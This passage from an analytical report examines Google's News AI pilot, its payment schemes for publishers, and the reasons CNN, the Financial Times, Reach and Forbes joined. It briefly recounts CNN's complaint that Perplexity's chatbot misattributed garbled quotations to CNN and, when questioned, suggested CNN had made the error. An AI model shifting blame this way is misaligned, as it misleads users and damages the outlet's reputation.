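In the same audit, accuracy across all six chatbots was 79.3 per cent for Hindi, compared with 88.9 to 91.3 per cent for five other regional services, a gap that average scores hide. Even without the weakest chatbot, the error rate was about 16 per cent in Hindi and 5 to 8 per cent elsewhere. The pilot's first partners publish in German, Spanish, Portuguese and Indonesian as well as English, so good results in English would not show how well the features work in the other languages.

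The audit also traced most errors to retrieval, the step in which a system searches for sources, rather than to the model's reasoning about those sources. Story previews should be less prone to these errors because they begin with a known article and need no search. An audio briefing may combine several articles about one event, so its system can still choose an outdated report or mix up two similar stories. Infographics need accurate numbers and a suitable chart, which neither the Stanford nor the EBU test measured.

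In April 2026 The New York Times reported that a test of AI Overviews found one in ten answers wrong, according to CJR. AI Overviews respond to searches of every kind, so the figure is not an error rate for news, and it applies even less to summaries of a single article.

A suitable test of these features would compare each preview, script or graphic with its source article and count false statements, altered quotations, wrong figures and omissions that change the meaning. For example, if an article reports that police arrested a man and released him without charge the next day, a preview that mentions only the arrest contains no false statement, but it will mislead people who read it without clicking through to the article. Question-answering tests rarely detect this kind of error.

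Google relies partly on warnings. The notice on the Post's previews is at the top, where readers will see it. 9to5Google found the audio player's warning, "AI can make mistakes", in the feedback menu, which many listeners will never open, although the hosts do introduce themselves as AI. Warnings may not achieve much anyway. TWiT's *How Accurate Are Google’s AI Overviews* describes a similar notice on AI Overviews and argues that less experienced users take the answers at face value because they appear above everything else. Story previews also appear at the top of their page, and they carry the name of a trusted newspaper.

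### The Summarizer API

Google has offered news organisations another summarising tool, apparently outside the pilot. In February 2026 it demonstrated the tool, Summarizer API, at a meeting in New York with major outlets including The Washington Post, NPR and the American magazine publisher People Inc., according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media Outlets* (2026). Google asked them to put their phones away and not to record anything. The reception was cool. Three people familiar with the meeting described it to Bloomberg anonymously.

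The presenter was a product manager who works on applications related to Chrome, Google's web browser. Chrome has a web developer tool with the same name as the feature demonstrated, which lets a website's code ask a small AI model in the visitor's browser to shorten a text. If Google was demonstrating that tool or a version of it, a publisher could show summaries on its own site and keep the visit and the advertising. A browser could also offer summaries of any page, whether or not the publisher wanted them, which publishers would have more reason to dislike. It is unclear from the public part of Bloomberg's account which version the guests saw.

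The Post's presence shows that a partner in the pilot does not necessarily welcome Google's next AI product. The Post had allowed previews on its Google News page two months earlier and was making its own AI podcasts.

### Whether the features produce "more engaged audiences"

Google does not appear to have published data on whether the pilot achieves its stated aim of more engaged audiences. The launch post and Loew's August update contain no figures on how many people use the previews or briefings, how often they click, or what they do afterwards. PPC Land pointed out in December 2025 that the claim would need traffic and engagement data to support it.

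Google does publish such figures for other features. For Preferred Sources, which lets people choose outlets they want to see more often in Search, Stein and Zaidi wrote that users click to a site "twice as much on average" after picking it. Loew reported that people had selected more than 600,000 different sources by August 2026. The claim about clicks is hard to interpret, because people pick outlets they already like and might have started reading them more anyway.

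Google could also describe an audience as more "engaged" even if it had shrunk. If previews halved a newspaper's visitors but the remaining ones each read twice as many articles, the audience would be more engaged and the total number of articles read would be the same. A publisher that relies on subscriptions might accept that result, but one that relies on advertising might not, especially if it earned most of its revenue from people who came for a single article.

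Google selects articles that are already popular for previews, so those articles would probably attract more clicks than others even if the previews had no effect. A fair test would show the preview to a random half of the people who open a publication's page and compare the two groups' clicks, reading time and later visits. Google could run such a test, since it told CJR that it conducts tens of thousands of live traffic experiments a year. Publishers can count the readers who arrive, but they depend on Google to tell them how many people read a preview and left.

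## How Google pays, and how much

Neither Google nor any partner has disclosed a fee in the News AI pilot. The closest thing to a price comes from Ponsford (2026), who reported in *The prisoner’s dilemma* in August that The Guardian and the Financial Times were earning "single figure millions" a year from their agreements. That could be anywhere from one million to almost ten million, presumably in pounds.

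Google's other payment schemes include the older News Showcase and the AI contribution pilot, which pays for contributions to AI answers.

| | News Showcase | News AI pilot | AI contribution pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | An agreement to supply panels of articles for Google News | An agreement that grants enhanced content rights | Google's judgement that a page contributed significantly to an AI answer |
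| Who sets the price | Google and the publisher, by agreement | Google and the publisher, by agreement; reportedly on take-it-or-leave-it terms | Google alone, by an undisclosed formula |
| What the publisher can see | Its own fee | Its own fee; whether Google also shares usage data is unknown | A monthly earnings figure, with some history but no breakdown |
| Size | More than 2,800 publications in 33 countries | 400 publications | About 100 publishers |
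| Sums known | $1 billion pledged over three years; more than £1 million a year reported for large British groups | None disclosed; single-figure millions a year reported for The Guardian and the Financial Times | None disclosed; reports range from under $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year |

Google also pays more than 5,500 European publications through Extended News Previews, which it set up to comply with European copyright law. Erickson says in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that these payments cover the display of press content in Search, "including in Search generative AI features". Some European publishers may therefore be paid for AI uses of their work without being in either pilot.

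### News Showcase

News Showcase began as a licensing programme in June 2020. In a post later that year, Google said it was testing the product with ten outlets in Germany and Brazil, including Der Spiegel, and discussing paying publishers to give readers free access to paywalled articles. It also described the 24 billion visits a month that Google News and Search sent to publishers as "hugely valuable". For most of Google's history, publishers let it copy their pages in return for those visits.

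Google pledged $1 billion over the first three years, and Ponsford wrote in December 2025 that it had distributed at least that much. He reports that national publishers and the bigger regional groups in Britain each received more than £1 million a year for appearing in "an obscure corner of Google News". An even split of $1 billion over three years among today's 2,800 publications would give each about $120,000 a year.

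Many in the industry see Showcase as a way for Google to buy goodwill and head off regulation. Ponsford notes that Google paid most generously in Australia, where it faced the toughest legislators. If that is right, the fees depended more on political pressure than on how many people read the panels, and are a poor measure of what news is worth to Google.

In December 2025 the media consultant David Buttle, writing for Press Gazette, warned that the new AI deals might follow the same pattern. Google would sign commercial partnerships for products of little value to either side, while the contract terms secured its access to content for search and AI. It would sign the largest publishers first to set market norms, then expand only as far as it needed content. The first partners were mostly large. Buttle also expected smaller publishers to be left out, but by October 2026 the pilot included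 local newsrooms in Wyoming and Illinois.

Press Gazette asked Google whether AI deals were replacing Showcase deals. Google said it was still renewing Showcase agreements, but according to other reports, publishers who decline the AI terms will lose their Showcase fees.

### What is known about the News AI fee

According to Ponsford, the agreements run for two years. He gives the income from them as an annual sum, which suggests a fixed fee. No report mentions a payment per article, summary or listener, but a contract could also include a smaller variable fee without outsiders knowing.

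One major publisher told Ponsford that it planned to sign and that it could leave with 90 days' notice. It is unclear whether other contracts have this clause or whether Google can use it too. If Google can, a two-year agreement guarantees a publisher only about three months of income at any time.

Ponsford reports that Google offered take-it-or-leave-it terms, whereas the Financial Times's chief executive spoke in February of a long negotiation. Both accounts may be true, since Google could have negotiated with a well-known early partner and later offered the same terms to others as a standard package. The pilot had about 200 publications in June and August, and 400 by mid-October. Adding that many in about ten weeks would have been hard with individually negotiated contracts, though a few large groups with many titles could also explain the increase.

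Ponsford also reports that the deals Google is offering most major British news publishers include access to their content for training, grounding and AI Mode. This supports The Information's June report that Google was seeking training rights, although both reports rely on unnamed sources. A fee of a few million a year may therefore cover these uses as well as story previews.

One fee covers several rights, so none of them has a separate price. Jason Kint, who heads Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, believes this is deliberate. He told Ponsford that Google wants to get what it needs "without putting a direct monetary value to the content licensing", since paying everyone for licences would cut into its margins. Kint represents companies that want higher payments, but whatever Google's motive, a publisher that receives £3 million for display, direct feeds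 and training together can't show a court or a rival AI company what the training rights alone were worth.

Another source, who Ponsford says has close knowledge of Google, called the agreements "no-sue deals" and said Google was "renting peace". On that view, the fee depends partly on how much trouble a publisher could cause in court, so a small newspaper that could not afford a lawsuit could expect a smaller fee than The Guardian, even if Google used its articles just as often.

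### How the AI contribution pilot works

The first public trace of the AI contribution pilot appeared in April 2026, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) noticed links to it in Google's support pages. The site guessed that it was a new report on how often AI answers cited a website. In September Davies and Guaglione described screenshots of an earnings panel, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*, reproduced text from Google's help document. The process works like this:

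1. A publisher with access to the pilot sees a welcome screen in Search Console, Google's free dashboard for website owners. It accepts the programme's terms and gives its payment details.
2. Someone asks a question in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app, and Google's system generates an answer with the help of web pages.
3. Google decides whether any of the publisher's pages contributed "significantly" to the answer.
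4. If one did, Google puts a value on the contribution and adds it to the publisher's earnings.
5. Search Console shows a monthly earnings figure and the status of bank transfers. The transfers can differ from the estimated earnings because of tax or local payment thresholds.
6. The publisher can cancel at any time.

The help document limits the third step to the phase of generation in which web content can influence the answer. Google may also use a page afterwards to confirm a fact or supply a link, but the publisher earns nothing for that use. Suppose someone asks why a bridge in their town has closed. The model writes its answer from a local newspaper's report, and the system then checks the date against a television station's website and adds a link to that site. Only the newspaper can earn money, even though the visible link goes to the station. A publisher therefore can't check its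 earnings by counting the links to its site in AI answers.

Google has not explained how it measures a contribution. One possible method is to regenerate the answer without a given page and measure how much the answer changes. Under that method, a page would score highly if it were the only source for the answer, and close to zero if it repeated what ten others reported.

The reported earnings fit such a method, though they don't prove that Google uses it. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, according to publishers, subjects with strong niche interest and little competing coverage, including anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Such a method would be bad for general news, because when a newspaper breaks a story, dozens of outlets may rewrite it within the hour, and Google's system could then write nearly the same answer without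 the original. Unless the formula rewards being first, the newspaper that paid for the reporting might earn little more than the outlets that copied it.

### What participants earn

The known figures come from The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, which cites people familiar with the tests. Other outlets repeated them with small differences that change their meaning. *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search* (Keys, 2026), published by the American media news site The Desk, reports that at least one large publication had earned more than $1 million, smaller ones had received around $50,000 to $60,000 since joining, and a few had received well under $1,000 "on a monthly basis".

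The original wording implies lower payments to the smallest sites. In the passage, quoted in Schwartz's (2026) *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, smaller sites earned less than $1,000 "over several months". A site earning just under $1,000 a month would make almost $12,000 a year, but one that took four months to earn that amount would make less than $3,000. According to the passage, the $50,000 to $60,000 went to a single publisher, which had joined a few months earlier and said the money was a small part of its business. If "a few months" means four, that publisher was earning at a rate of $150,000 to $180,000 a year. The million-dollar participant joined early and earns that sum annually.

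For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1 per cent of advertising revenue. A site that sells $1 million of advertising a year would receive less than $1,000. At the same rate, the top earner would need more than $1 billion in advertising revenue to receive its $1 million. The Information's sources said the money is a larger share of that publisher's revenue than of the smaller sites', so it probably receives a much higher rate.

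Even if all 100 participants earned $1 million a year, which the reports contradict, the program would cost Google $100 million a year, compared with an average of $333 million a year under its original Showcase pledge.

#### The complaints

One source told Davies and Guaglione, "It's quite black box." The panel in Search Console shows how much a publisher earned but not which pages earned it, which questions they helped to answer or what rate Google applied. Participants told The Information that payments rise and fall from month to month without explanation. A publisher whose payment falls by half can't tell whether fewer people asked about its subjects, competitors published better pages or Google changed the formula.

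An executive at one participating publisher thought Google was testing a new kind of deal, in which it uses the content and then decides what that content is worth. Unlike a seller in an ordinary sale, the publisher learns the price only after handing over its content, and if it objects, it can only leave. Others in the trial see some benefit, because the earnings may show them which content is valuable to Google's AI, and they can adapt theirs to match. A single monthly figure is a poor guide for that, though a site that covers only one subject could learn something from it.

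Critics also told Davies and Guaglione that the scheme looked like a legal "fig leaf", something Google could show courts and regulators at little cost. Google answered that the scheme is an early pilot that it hopes will teach it how to reward good content, and that the payments come on top of the visits and tools it already gives publishers. Small payments are consistent with both accounts, because Google would have reason to keep them low whether it was still testing a formula or only wanted to be able to say that it pays. Larger payments and a published method would count in favour of Google's explanation.

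The trial extends well beyond news and has appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones. For a small site with no prospect of a negotiated contract, a few hundred dollars for work already published is extra income. A large publisher may worry that joining would make Google's valuation look like an accepted market price.

### Google's June 2026 statements on "value exchange"

In June 2026 Google set out its general position on payment in the post by Erickson, its vice president for government affairs, and in the policy paper on AI governance. Both say Google is exploring "new types of partnership and value-exchange models". The headline on Brooker's report said Google accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with publishers, which goes somewhat further than either document. The policy paper says AI companies should recognise rights holders' desire for "beneficial pathways",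 but it gives no rate and no principle for setting one.

According to both documents, Google pays for grounding on a trial basis and buys access to specialised non-public material, including creative and educational content. Erickson also describes the News AI pilot and says Google expected to expand it during 2026 and 2027. According to the policy paper, Google considers collaborations like these "most likely to be sustainable for developers and meaningful for the ecosystem".

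Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* reports that Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, told British lawmakers that Google was willing to pay for controlled access, which could mean archives, datasets, APIs or work that its owner has withheld from training. She also said that copyright may apply to "expressive" AI answers, which contain a brand, a link or an attribution, but that in Google's view it does not apply to "non-expressive" answers, which contain none of these.

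This distinction could reward Google for not naming its sources. If two answers both rely on a newspaper's investigation and only one names the newspaper, Google might owe money for that answer and nothing for the other. A publishing executive told Digiday that leaving out the source does not reduce the value Google takes from the reporting. Danielle Coffey, who leads the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, said what Google is willing to pay for is "mostly immaterial", because the question is what the law requires.

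Google has also argued that news is worth little to it. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025), by Google's director of economics, describes a test that removed European news from the results of 1 per cent of users in eight EU countries. Those users visited Google only slightly less often, and its advertising revenue did not change significantly. Google was negotiating payments under European copyright law at the time, so it had an interest in a low estimate of news's value.

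The result is plausible, since few advertisers want to appear beside a search for war news, while many will pay to appear beside one for car insurance. But it doesn't show what news is worth to an AI product, because the test measured only what Google lost when some search results disappeared. It left out how much worse Gemini's answers about current events would be without journalism, and how many people would then switch to a competitor. An essay on AI licensing from Brookings, an American research institute, argues for valuing journalism at every stage of AI development and use. It contends that publishers lost a great deal in the search and social media eras by accepting referral traffic as the measure of their worth to platforms.

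### How other AI companies' deals compare

In September 2025, three months before the pilot began, People Inc. chief executive Neil Vogel said at a conference that Google had so far refused to pay for content. He said other big AI companies were paying, even if some people thought they were paying too little (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's agreements differ from Google's in form and number. Davies and Guaglione contrast Google's approach with the large lump sums that OpenAI and others have paid to major news publishers, and Ponsford says that OpenAI typically signs one major publisher in each country. Some of OpenAI's contracts also have a variable part. Digiday describes its 2023 deals with The Associated Press and Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild and Politico, as hybrids in which payment reflects continued use as well as access.

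The other three companies started later. In May 2025, Amazon signed a multi-year agreement with The New York Times that lets it use the paper's content for training and show summaries and extracts in products such as Alexa. In December 2025, days before Google launched its pilot, Meta announced several agreements to supply its chatbot with current news. Microsoft has moved towards payment by use, through a marketplace where publishers set terms and AI companies pay for the content their products use. Google's AI contribution pilot is similar, except that Google sets the terms.

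The headline total of one of these deals can't be compared directly with a Google fee, because the deals cover different numbers of years and titles. For example, a hypothetical contract worth $50 million over five years for ten titles pays $1 million per title a year, while one worth $4 million over two years for a single title pays $2 million a year. The rights can also differ, with one contract including training and another only display. Some AI companies also pay partly in credits for their own software, which are worth less than cash to a publisher that wouldn't otherwise have bought it.

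### A worked example of fixed and usage payments

Publishers who spoke to Digiday wanted hybrid deals from Google, with a flat fee plus a payment tied to usage. The example below shows why, using only hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a newspaper and Google expect the newspaper's articles to contribute to 200 million AI answers a year. They consider three contracts that would each pay $2 million at that level of use: a fixed fee of $2 million, one cent per answer, or a fixed $1 million plus half a cent per answer. Suppose also that each answer costs the newspaper half a cent in advertising revenue because some readers no longer visit its site. The table shows the payment under each contract and what remains after that loss.

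| AI answers in the year | Fixed fee | Usage payment | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million (use halves) | $2m paid, $1.5m left | $1m paid, $0.5m left | $1.5m paid, $1m left |
| 200 million (as expected) | $2m paid, $1m left | $2m paid, $1m left | $2m paid, $1m left |
| 400 million (use doubles) | $2m paid, $0 left | $4m paid, $2m left | $3m paid, $1m left |

Because a fixed fee stays the same however much AI uses a newspaper's journalism, a publisher that accepts one is in effect betting that use won't grow much during the contract. If use doubles, the newspaper loses as much advertising revenue as the fee brings in, while Google's cost per answer falls from one cent to half a cent. If use halves, the newspaper does well and Google pays two cents per answer.

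With the usage payment, Google always pays one cent per answer, so the newspaper earns more when use grows. A fall in use would halve the payment and might force the newspaper to cut staff it had budgeted for. The hybrid leaves the newspaper with $1 million in every case, because the half-cent payment exactly replaces the half-cent loss.

If the News AI pilot pays a fixed fee, as the reports suggest, publishers won't earn more during the two-year term if Google's use of their work grows. They can ask for more when they renew, and a 90-day exit clause lets them leave sooner. However, one commercial executive told Digiday that publishers should assume the upfront payment is the last they will receive.

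The AI contribution pilot is riskier for publishers than the usage contract in the table, because Google can change the rate as well as the volume. If use doubled to 400 million answers and Google cut the rate to half a cent, the newspaper would still receive $2 million and would have nothing left after its losses. A contract could prevent this by fixing the rate in advance and letting the publisher audit the count. To choose a rate that covers its losses, the newspaper would also need to know how many visits it loses to each AI answer, which it can't work out without Google's data on people who read an answer and never clicked.

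## CNN's multi-year agreement and those of Reach, Axios and the Financial Times

CNN, the Financial Times and Reach all gave reasons when they signed, and these statements are the best evidence of why publishers joined the pilot. The reasons differ partly because the three companies earn money in different ways.

### CNN's statement

CNN announced a "strategic multi-year partnership" with Google in a press release on 15 October 2026. It said it would give Google enhanced content rights for "experimental features in Google products", to explore how generative AI can "further drive engaged audiences" across its journalism. Stein and Zaidi had described the pilot in almost the same words in December 2025, so this part of the release probably follows Google's standard language and reveals little about what CNN negotiated.

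The release also quotes Sam Felix, CNN's senior vice president for strategic partnerships and business development, who said the deal opens "new pathways" for audiences to reach CNN's journalism and pays CNN for the delivery and use of its intellectual property "in connection with AI products". Felix added that Google's AI "has changed how people discover information and content" and that CNN would now use those tools to find audiences, but she did not mention that the same change may be reducing visits to CNN.

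In *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*, Katz (2026) notes that CNN had relied on Google for years to help audiences find its journalism. Katz adds that payment does not necessarily give a publisher more control over how readers find it. Felix's new pathways also run through Google's products, so the deal may pay CNN for its dependence on Google without reducing it.

Felix also helps run the AI strategy that CNN credits with safeguarding its intellectual property. When she joined in February 2025, CNN made her responsible for partnerships with technology platforms and for coordinating its AI initiatives worldwide (CNN, 2025).

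CNN's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, filed five months before the Google deal, suggests what "safeguarding" means. CNN's *Complaint* (2026) says CNN licenses content only on "narrowly tailored terms", which limit how much content a licensee may use and how. Licensees may not scrape its websites and must collect material through channels that CNN specifies. If CNN held Google to the same rules, the contract limits what Google may do with each article and provides a direct feed. A direct feed would fit Felix's word "delivery". But CNN had an interest in appearing strict in court, and it was describing its licensing in general.

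### What the statement leaves out

CNN did not disclose the price, the exact length of the deal or whether it covers training, video or archives.

The only public figures for comparison come from other companies' deals. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* that News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, signed an agreement with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. That figure is a poor guide to CNN's price because it is a maximum, covers a group with several large titles, and comes from a deal with Meta rather than Google. "Multi-year" could mean as little as two years, the length Ponsford reported for the pilot's agreements.

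Keys (2026), in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*, wrote that the deal would let Google use the channel's journalism to train its AI tools, as did the summary line of Katz's column. CNN's statement does not mention training, as Katz had noted four days before the column. The claim may be right, but neither article gives evidence for it from the contract. Keys also described the whole pilot as payment for training, which the launch post does not say.

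Video matters more for CNN than for any newspaper in the pilot. Its All Access subscription includes live channels, on-demand video, documentary series and films as well as articles. The features Google has described so far work mainly from text, though the cards in the Google News app also show visuals. Google would need video rights to answer questions with news clips or to train a model on footage. Felix's phrase "unique intellectual property" could include video, but CNN may have used it only because it sounds more valuable than "articles".

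CNN has been broadcasting since 1980, so its archive covers more than four decades. Like a newspaper's archive, it probably contains material that CNN can't license on its own, such as footage from agencies and other broadcasters. An agreement limited to CNN.com articles would be much simpler to write and would be enough for story previews and audio briefings.

### CNN's new owner

The Google agreement was CNN's first partnership after Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of Warner Bros Discovery, according to the Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg's site. Reuters linked it to chief executive David Ellison's aim of making the combined company a technology-driven media business.

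The timing suggests that Ellison had little to do with the deal. The takeover closed in October 2026, so Paramount Skydance had owned CNN for about two weeks at most when CNN announced the partnership. A multi-year contract usually takes longer than that to negotiate. Under its previous owner, CNN had also hired Felix to pursue such partnerships and made an AI agreement with Meta. Ellison's company could presumably have delayed the announcement, so the deal did not conflict with its plans. CNN's later decisions on signing more such deals or licensing more of its video will be better evidence of the new owner's influence.

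### The agreement with Meta and the lawsuit against Perplexity

Sicurella reports that CNN, Fox News and USA Today were among the partners that agreed in December 2025 to supply news to Meta's chatbot. CNN agreed to supply this general-purpose chatbot ten months before its deal with Google.

CNN's agreement with Perplexity had failed shortly before. Perplexity runs an "answer engine", which searches the web and writes a reply from what it finds. According to CNN's complaint, the two companies agreed a term sheet, or outline contract, that took effect on 1 October 2025. CNN would have been paid to let subscribers to Comet Plus, Perplexity's paid news service, read CNN's paywalled articles. The companies had 60 days to complete the contract, but Perplexity promoted the partnership in the press the next day.

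CNN and Perplexity ended the term sheet on 24 November because they could not agree on several issues, including limits on how Perplexity could use CNN's content in its answers. On 10 December, the day Google launched its pilot, CNN sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop using CNN's content and name. CNN says Perplexity never replied.

CNN sued Perplexity in a federal court in New York on 28 May 2026, alleging that it copied more than 17,000 articles, videos, images and other works. The main copyright claims concern grounding, although Keys describes the case as a dispute about training. CNN claims that Perplexity copied its pages into a search index and fed them to language models, and that the resulting answers reproduce or closely paraphrase the articles.

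CNN supported the second claim with tests from May 2026. In one, Perplexity's Comet browser reproduced a subscriber-only CNN article word for word. In another, Perplexity's free search engine declined to give an article's full text, but a paid developer tool supplied it. CNN chose these examples, so they show that such copying can happen but not how often.

The complaint also includes trademark claims. Perplexity's chatbot told users that CNN was part of Comet Plus months after the companies had abandoned that plan. It also cited CNN as the source of garbled quotations from a football manager and, when questioned, suggested that CNN might have made a transcription error. A licensed product can damage a news outlet's name in the same way, so CNN has reason to want control over accuracy and branding in Google's features, although its press release mentions neither.

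A CNN spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2026) that "commercial operators can and must pay" for journalism that is expensive and often dangerous to produce. Perplexity's communications chief answered, "You can't copyright facts." That is correct under American law, but it doesn't address the allegation that Perplexity copied whole articles. Perplexity has since asked the judge to cut the case down substantially. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that the company argues it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts.

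The potential damages are hard to estimate. At the legal maximum of $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, 17,000 works would come to $2.55 billion, but a real award would almost certainly be far smaller. One reason is that a court might count articles registered together as one work, and six of the articles quoted in the complaint share a single copyright registration.

One passage in the complaint applies to Google as much as to Perplexity, though it doesn't name Google. CNN says it lets search engines use its content only to show it in "traditional search results", and in return expects them to send users to its sites rather than "keep users within their own search ecosystem". AI Overviews and AI Mode can do what CNN objects to. CNN has chosen to make a contract with Google but has not said whether it covers either product.

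The failed Perplexity deal shows that CNN was willing to sell even its paywalled articles to an AI company, but wanted limits on their use in answers. Google may have accepted such limits, or it may have paid enough for CNN to relax them. Or the agreement may not cover answers to users' questions.

### Whether the Google deal is exclusive

CNN can almost certainly still sell its journalism to other AI companies. On the day of the announcement, its spokesperson said that CNN had "multiple commercial partnerships and ongoing discussions with responsible industry players". CNN would be unlikely to mention those discussions if it had just promised its content to Google alone.

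Other partners in the pilot have signed with Google's competitors. Tobitt reports that the Financial Times has an agreement with OpenAI, and that the publisher of The Times of India signed one with OpenAI that could be worth about $5 million a year. Folha de S. Paulo settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by making an agreement with the company.

Google could still have secured narrower exclusivity. A contract might reserve one format for Google, such as conversational audio made from CNN's reports, or give it new material hours before other buyers. It might also require CNN to offer Google any better terms it gives a competitor. There is no public evidence that CNN agreed to such a clause, but the spokesperson's statement would still be true if it had.

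### The Financial Times and Reach

In the February speech announcing the Financial Times's deal, chief executive Jon Slade said the older online economy had rewarded "facsimiles and clickbait journalism", Tobitt reported. He described AI licensing as a chance to direct money to news organisations that check their stories and pay for investigations. He added that fair pay would also benefit AI companies by making their products more accurate.

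Slade also said that Google recognised "the things that matter to us in a licensing arrangement", but he did not name them. Together with his remark about a long negotiation, this suggests that the newspaper obtained some terms it had asked for. However, he had an obvious reason to present the deal favourably. He made no promise about what readers would gain.

Reach's chief executive, Piers North, argued that the company's live reporting, local knowledge and archives remain valuable as AI companies look for ways to distinguish their products, Abu-Fadel reports. His argument assumes that journalism is scarce while many companies can build a capable chatbot.

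Neither Reach nor Google said which features they would test, how Reach's articles would appear in them or how they would measure the results. They also did not commit to releasing the features to the public. Reach could therefore be paid for experiments that its readers never see, without gaining any of the audience that the pilot is supposed to build.

### Axios and the American local newsrooms

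Axios belongs to Cox Enterprises, which also owns The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, as Sicurella disclosed in that newspaper. Neither Sicurella nor Reuters quotes anyone from Axios on why it joined. Axios's very short articles make it an interesting test of story previews, because a summary can contain nearly all of a 200-word item, while a summary of a 3,000-word investigation leaves out much that a reader may still want. Axios also reaches many readers through email newsletters, so it may lose less when people stop clicking search results.

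Google's October post refers to "publishers of all sizes", and the four local or regional American organisations on its list have different interests. The Post and Courier sells subscriptions, so it has to consider whether a free preview will replace a paid visit. The Texas Tribune is a nonprofit that lets other outlets republish its work for free, so it has less reason to guard its text and would gain more from being widely read, as long as some readers donate.

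Oil City News and Shaw Media's papers are probably valuable to Google because they provide coverage that nobody else does. If only one newsroom attends a county meeting in Wyoming, Google has no other source for a summary of it. But that newsroom may have few other buyers and is unlikely to have a specialist in AI contracts, so it may not be able to negotiate a good price.

### How a company's income affects what it needs from the deal

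The table compares the three partners that explained their decisions.

| | CNN | Financial Times | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | New ways to reach audiences; payment for intellectual property | Fair pay for original reporting; more accurate AI products | Recognition of the value of live reporting, local knowledge and archives |
| Main sources of income | Television fees and advertising, with a newer digital subscription | Subscriptions | Print sales and online advertising |
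| Main risk from AI summaries | Fewer visits to its sites as cable television declines | Readers get the substance of paid articles free | Fewer page views, so less advertising |
| Stated length | "Multi-year" | None | None |

A lost visit costs these companies different amounts. Suppose AI summaries prevent 10,000 visits each to an advertising-funded site and a subscription newspaper. If the site earns 2p per visit, it loses £200. If one in 5,000 of the newspaper's missing visitors would have paid £300 for a year's subscription, it loses two subscribers and £600. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of visits matters most to an advertising-funded group, while a subscription newspaper cares more about who the missing visitors were.

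The two kinds of publisher also have different things to sell. Much of the Financial Times's journalism is paywalled, so Google needs its cooperation to get the full text reliably. Most of Reach's recent articles are free to read online, so its bargaining power depends more on older material that isn't online and on the promise of a direct, continuing supply. That may be why North emphasized archives so much.

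CNN has both problems, because it sells advertising on free pages and subscriptions to the rest. Article summaries barely affect its cable television income, since few people cancel cable because they read a preview in Google News, but that income is becoming less secure. In its complaint against Perplexity, CNN called its ability to earn money online "critical to its continued survival as a news network". Its websites and apps drew an average of 94 million people a month in the United States in 2025. A fixed fee from Google would have to be large to make up for even a modest fall in that audience, whereas a much smaller payment could cover a reporter's salary at a newsroom the size of Oil City News.

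## Forbes and income that does not depend on clicks

Forbes is on Google's October 2026 list of partners, but it does not appear to have said publicly why it joined. The best guide to its reasons is an interview that its chief executive, Sherry Phillips, gave eleven months earlier. Tobitt (2025), in *How Forbes CEO Sherry Phillips is responding to Google challenge*, reported that Forbes.com had 75.4 million visits in October 2025, 59 per cent fewer than a year before, which works out to a loss of more than 108 million visits. These figures are outside estimates by Similarweb, which also ranked Forbes 29th among English-language news sites, down from 14th less than a year earlier.

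### What Forbes has said about its income

Forbes does not publish its finances. Phillips said that programmatic advertising, which software sells automatically as pages load, was down, but that income from live events, branded content and licensing was "pretty steady" and the year had been "stable". Early in 2025, the company had announced plans to cut up to 5 per cent of its staff after missing its financial goals for 2024.

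Phillips blamed AI Overviews for the lost visits and gave an example. People used to open Forbes's list of billionaires, which carried advertising, to find out who the richest person in the world was. Google can now answer "Elon Musk" at the top of its results. Forbes then loses the advertising income and, Phillips complained, the credit for the answer.

Forbes has responded by putting more effort into business that doesn't depend on page views. It turned its 30 Under 30 list into a franchise, added a list of top online creators, and in October 2025 held a two-day event for creators in Los Angeles, sponsored by Walmart. Forbes also licenses 43 editions around the world and has a members' club in Madrid. Phillips said the aim was to be "not Google dependent or search dependent".

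At the time of the interview, Forbes had one small AI deal, which let Amazon's Alexa cite it in spoken answers such as "According to Forbes, it's Elon Musk." Listeners have nothing to click, so Forbes benefits from the payment and the mention of its name. Google similarly pays publishers in its pilot a fee and promises them clear attribution. That may be why Forbes joined, but neither company has confirmed it.

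Phillips told Tobitt that Forbes had no other AI partnerships because it wanted to develop its own products and data first. Forbes was also blocking AI crawlers and suing the AI company Cohere alongside other publishers. Phillips accused AI companies of "coming into our store" and reselling what they took. The objection was to taking content without payment, so it is consistent with joining a scheme that pays publishers.

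### The old exchange between Google and publishers

For more than two decades, Google copied publishers' pages into its index without paying, and publishers accepted this because Google sent them readers. A search showed a headline and a short extract, and when a reader clicked, the publisher could show advertising, offer a subscription or ask for an email address.

Research suggests that publishers benefited from news aggregators. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews studies which found that other publishers' traffic fell when Google News removed Associated Press articles, and that Spanish publishers lost visits when Google News was unavailable in Spain. People learned about articles from the headlines and extracts but still had reason to visit the publishers' sites.

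Google still needs publishers' pages to write good AI answers, but readers may get enough from an answer that they never visit the page, and the publisher earns nothing from them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to the open web. That figure does not measure what publishers lost, because many of those people only wanted a weather forecast or a sum.

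### Comparisons of searches with and without AI Overviews

Advanced Web Ranking, which sells software that tracks search rankings, analyses anonymised Search Console data on millions of American result pages every month for its *Google Organic CTR Study*. In July 2026 the first ordinary result had a click-through rate of 20.02 per cent on pages without an AI Overview and 9.69 per cent on pages with one. Overviews appeared on 43 per cent of desktop result pages.

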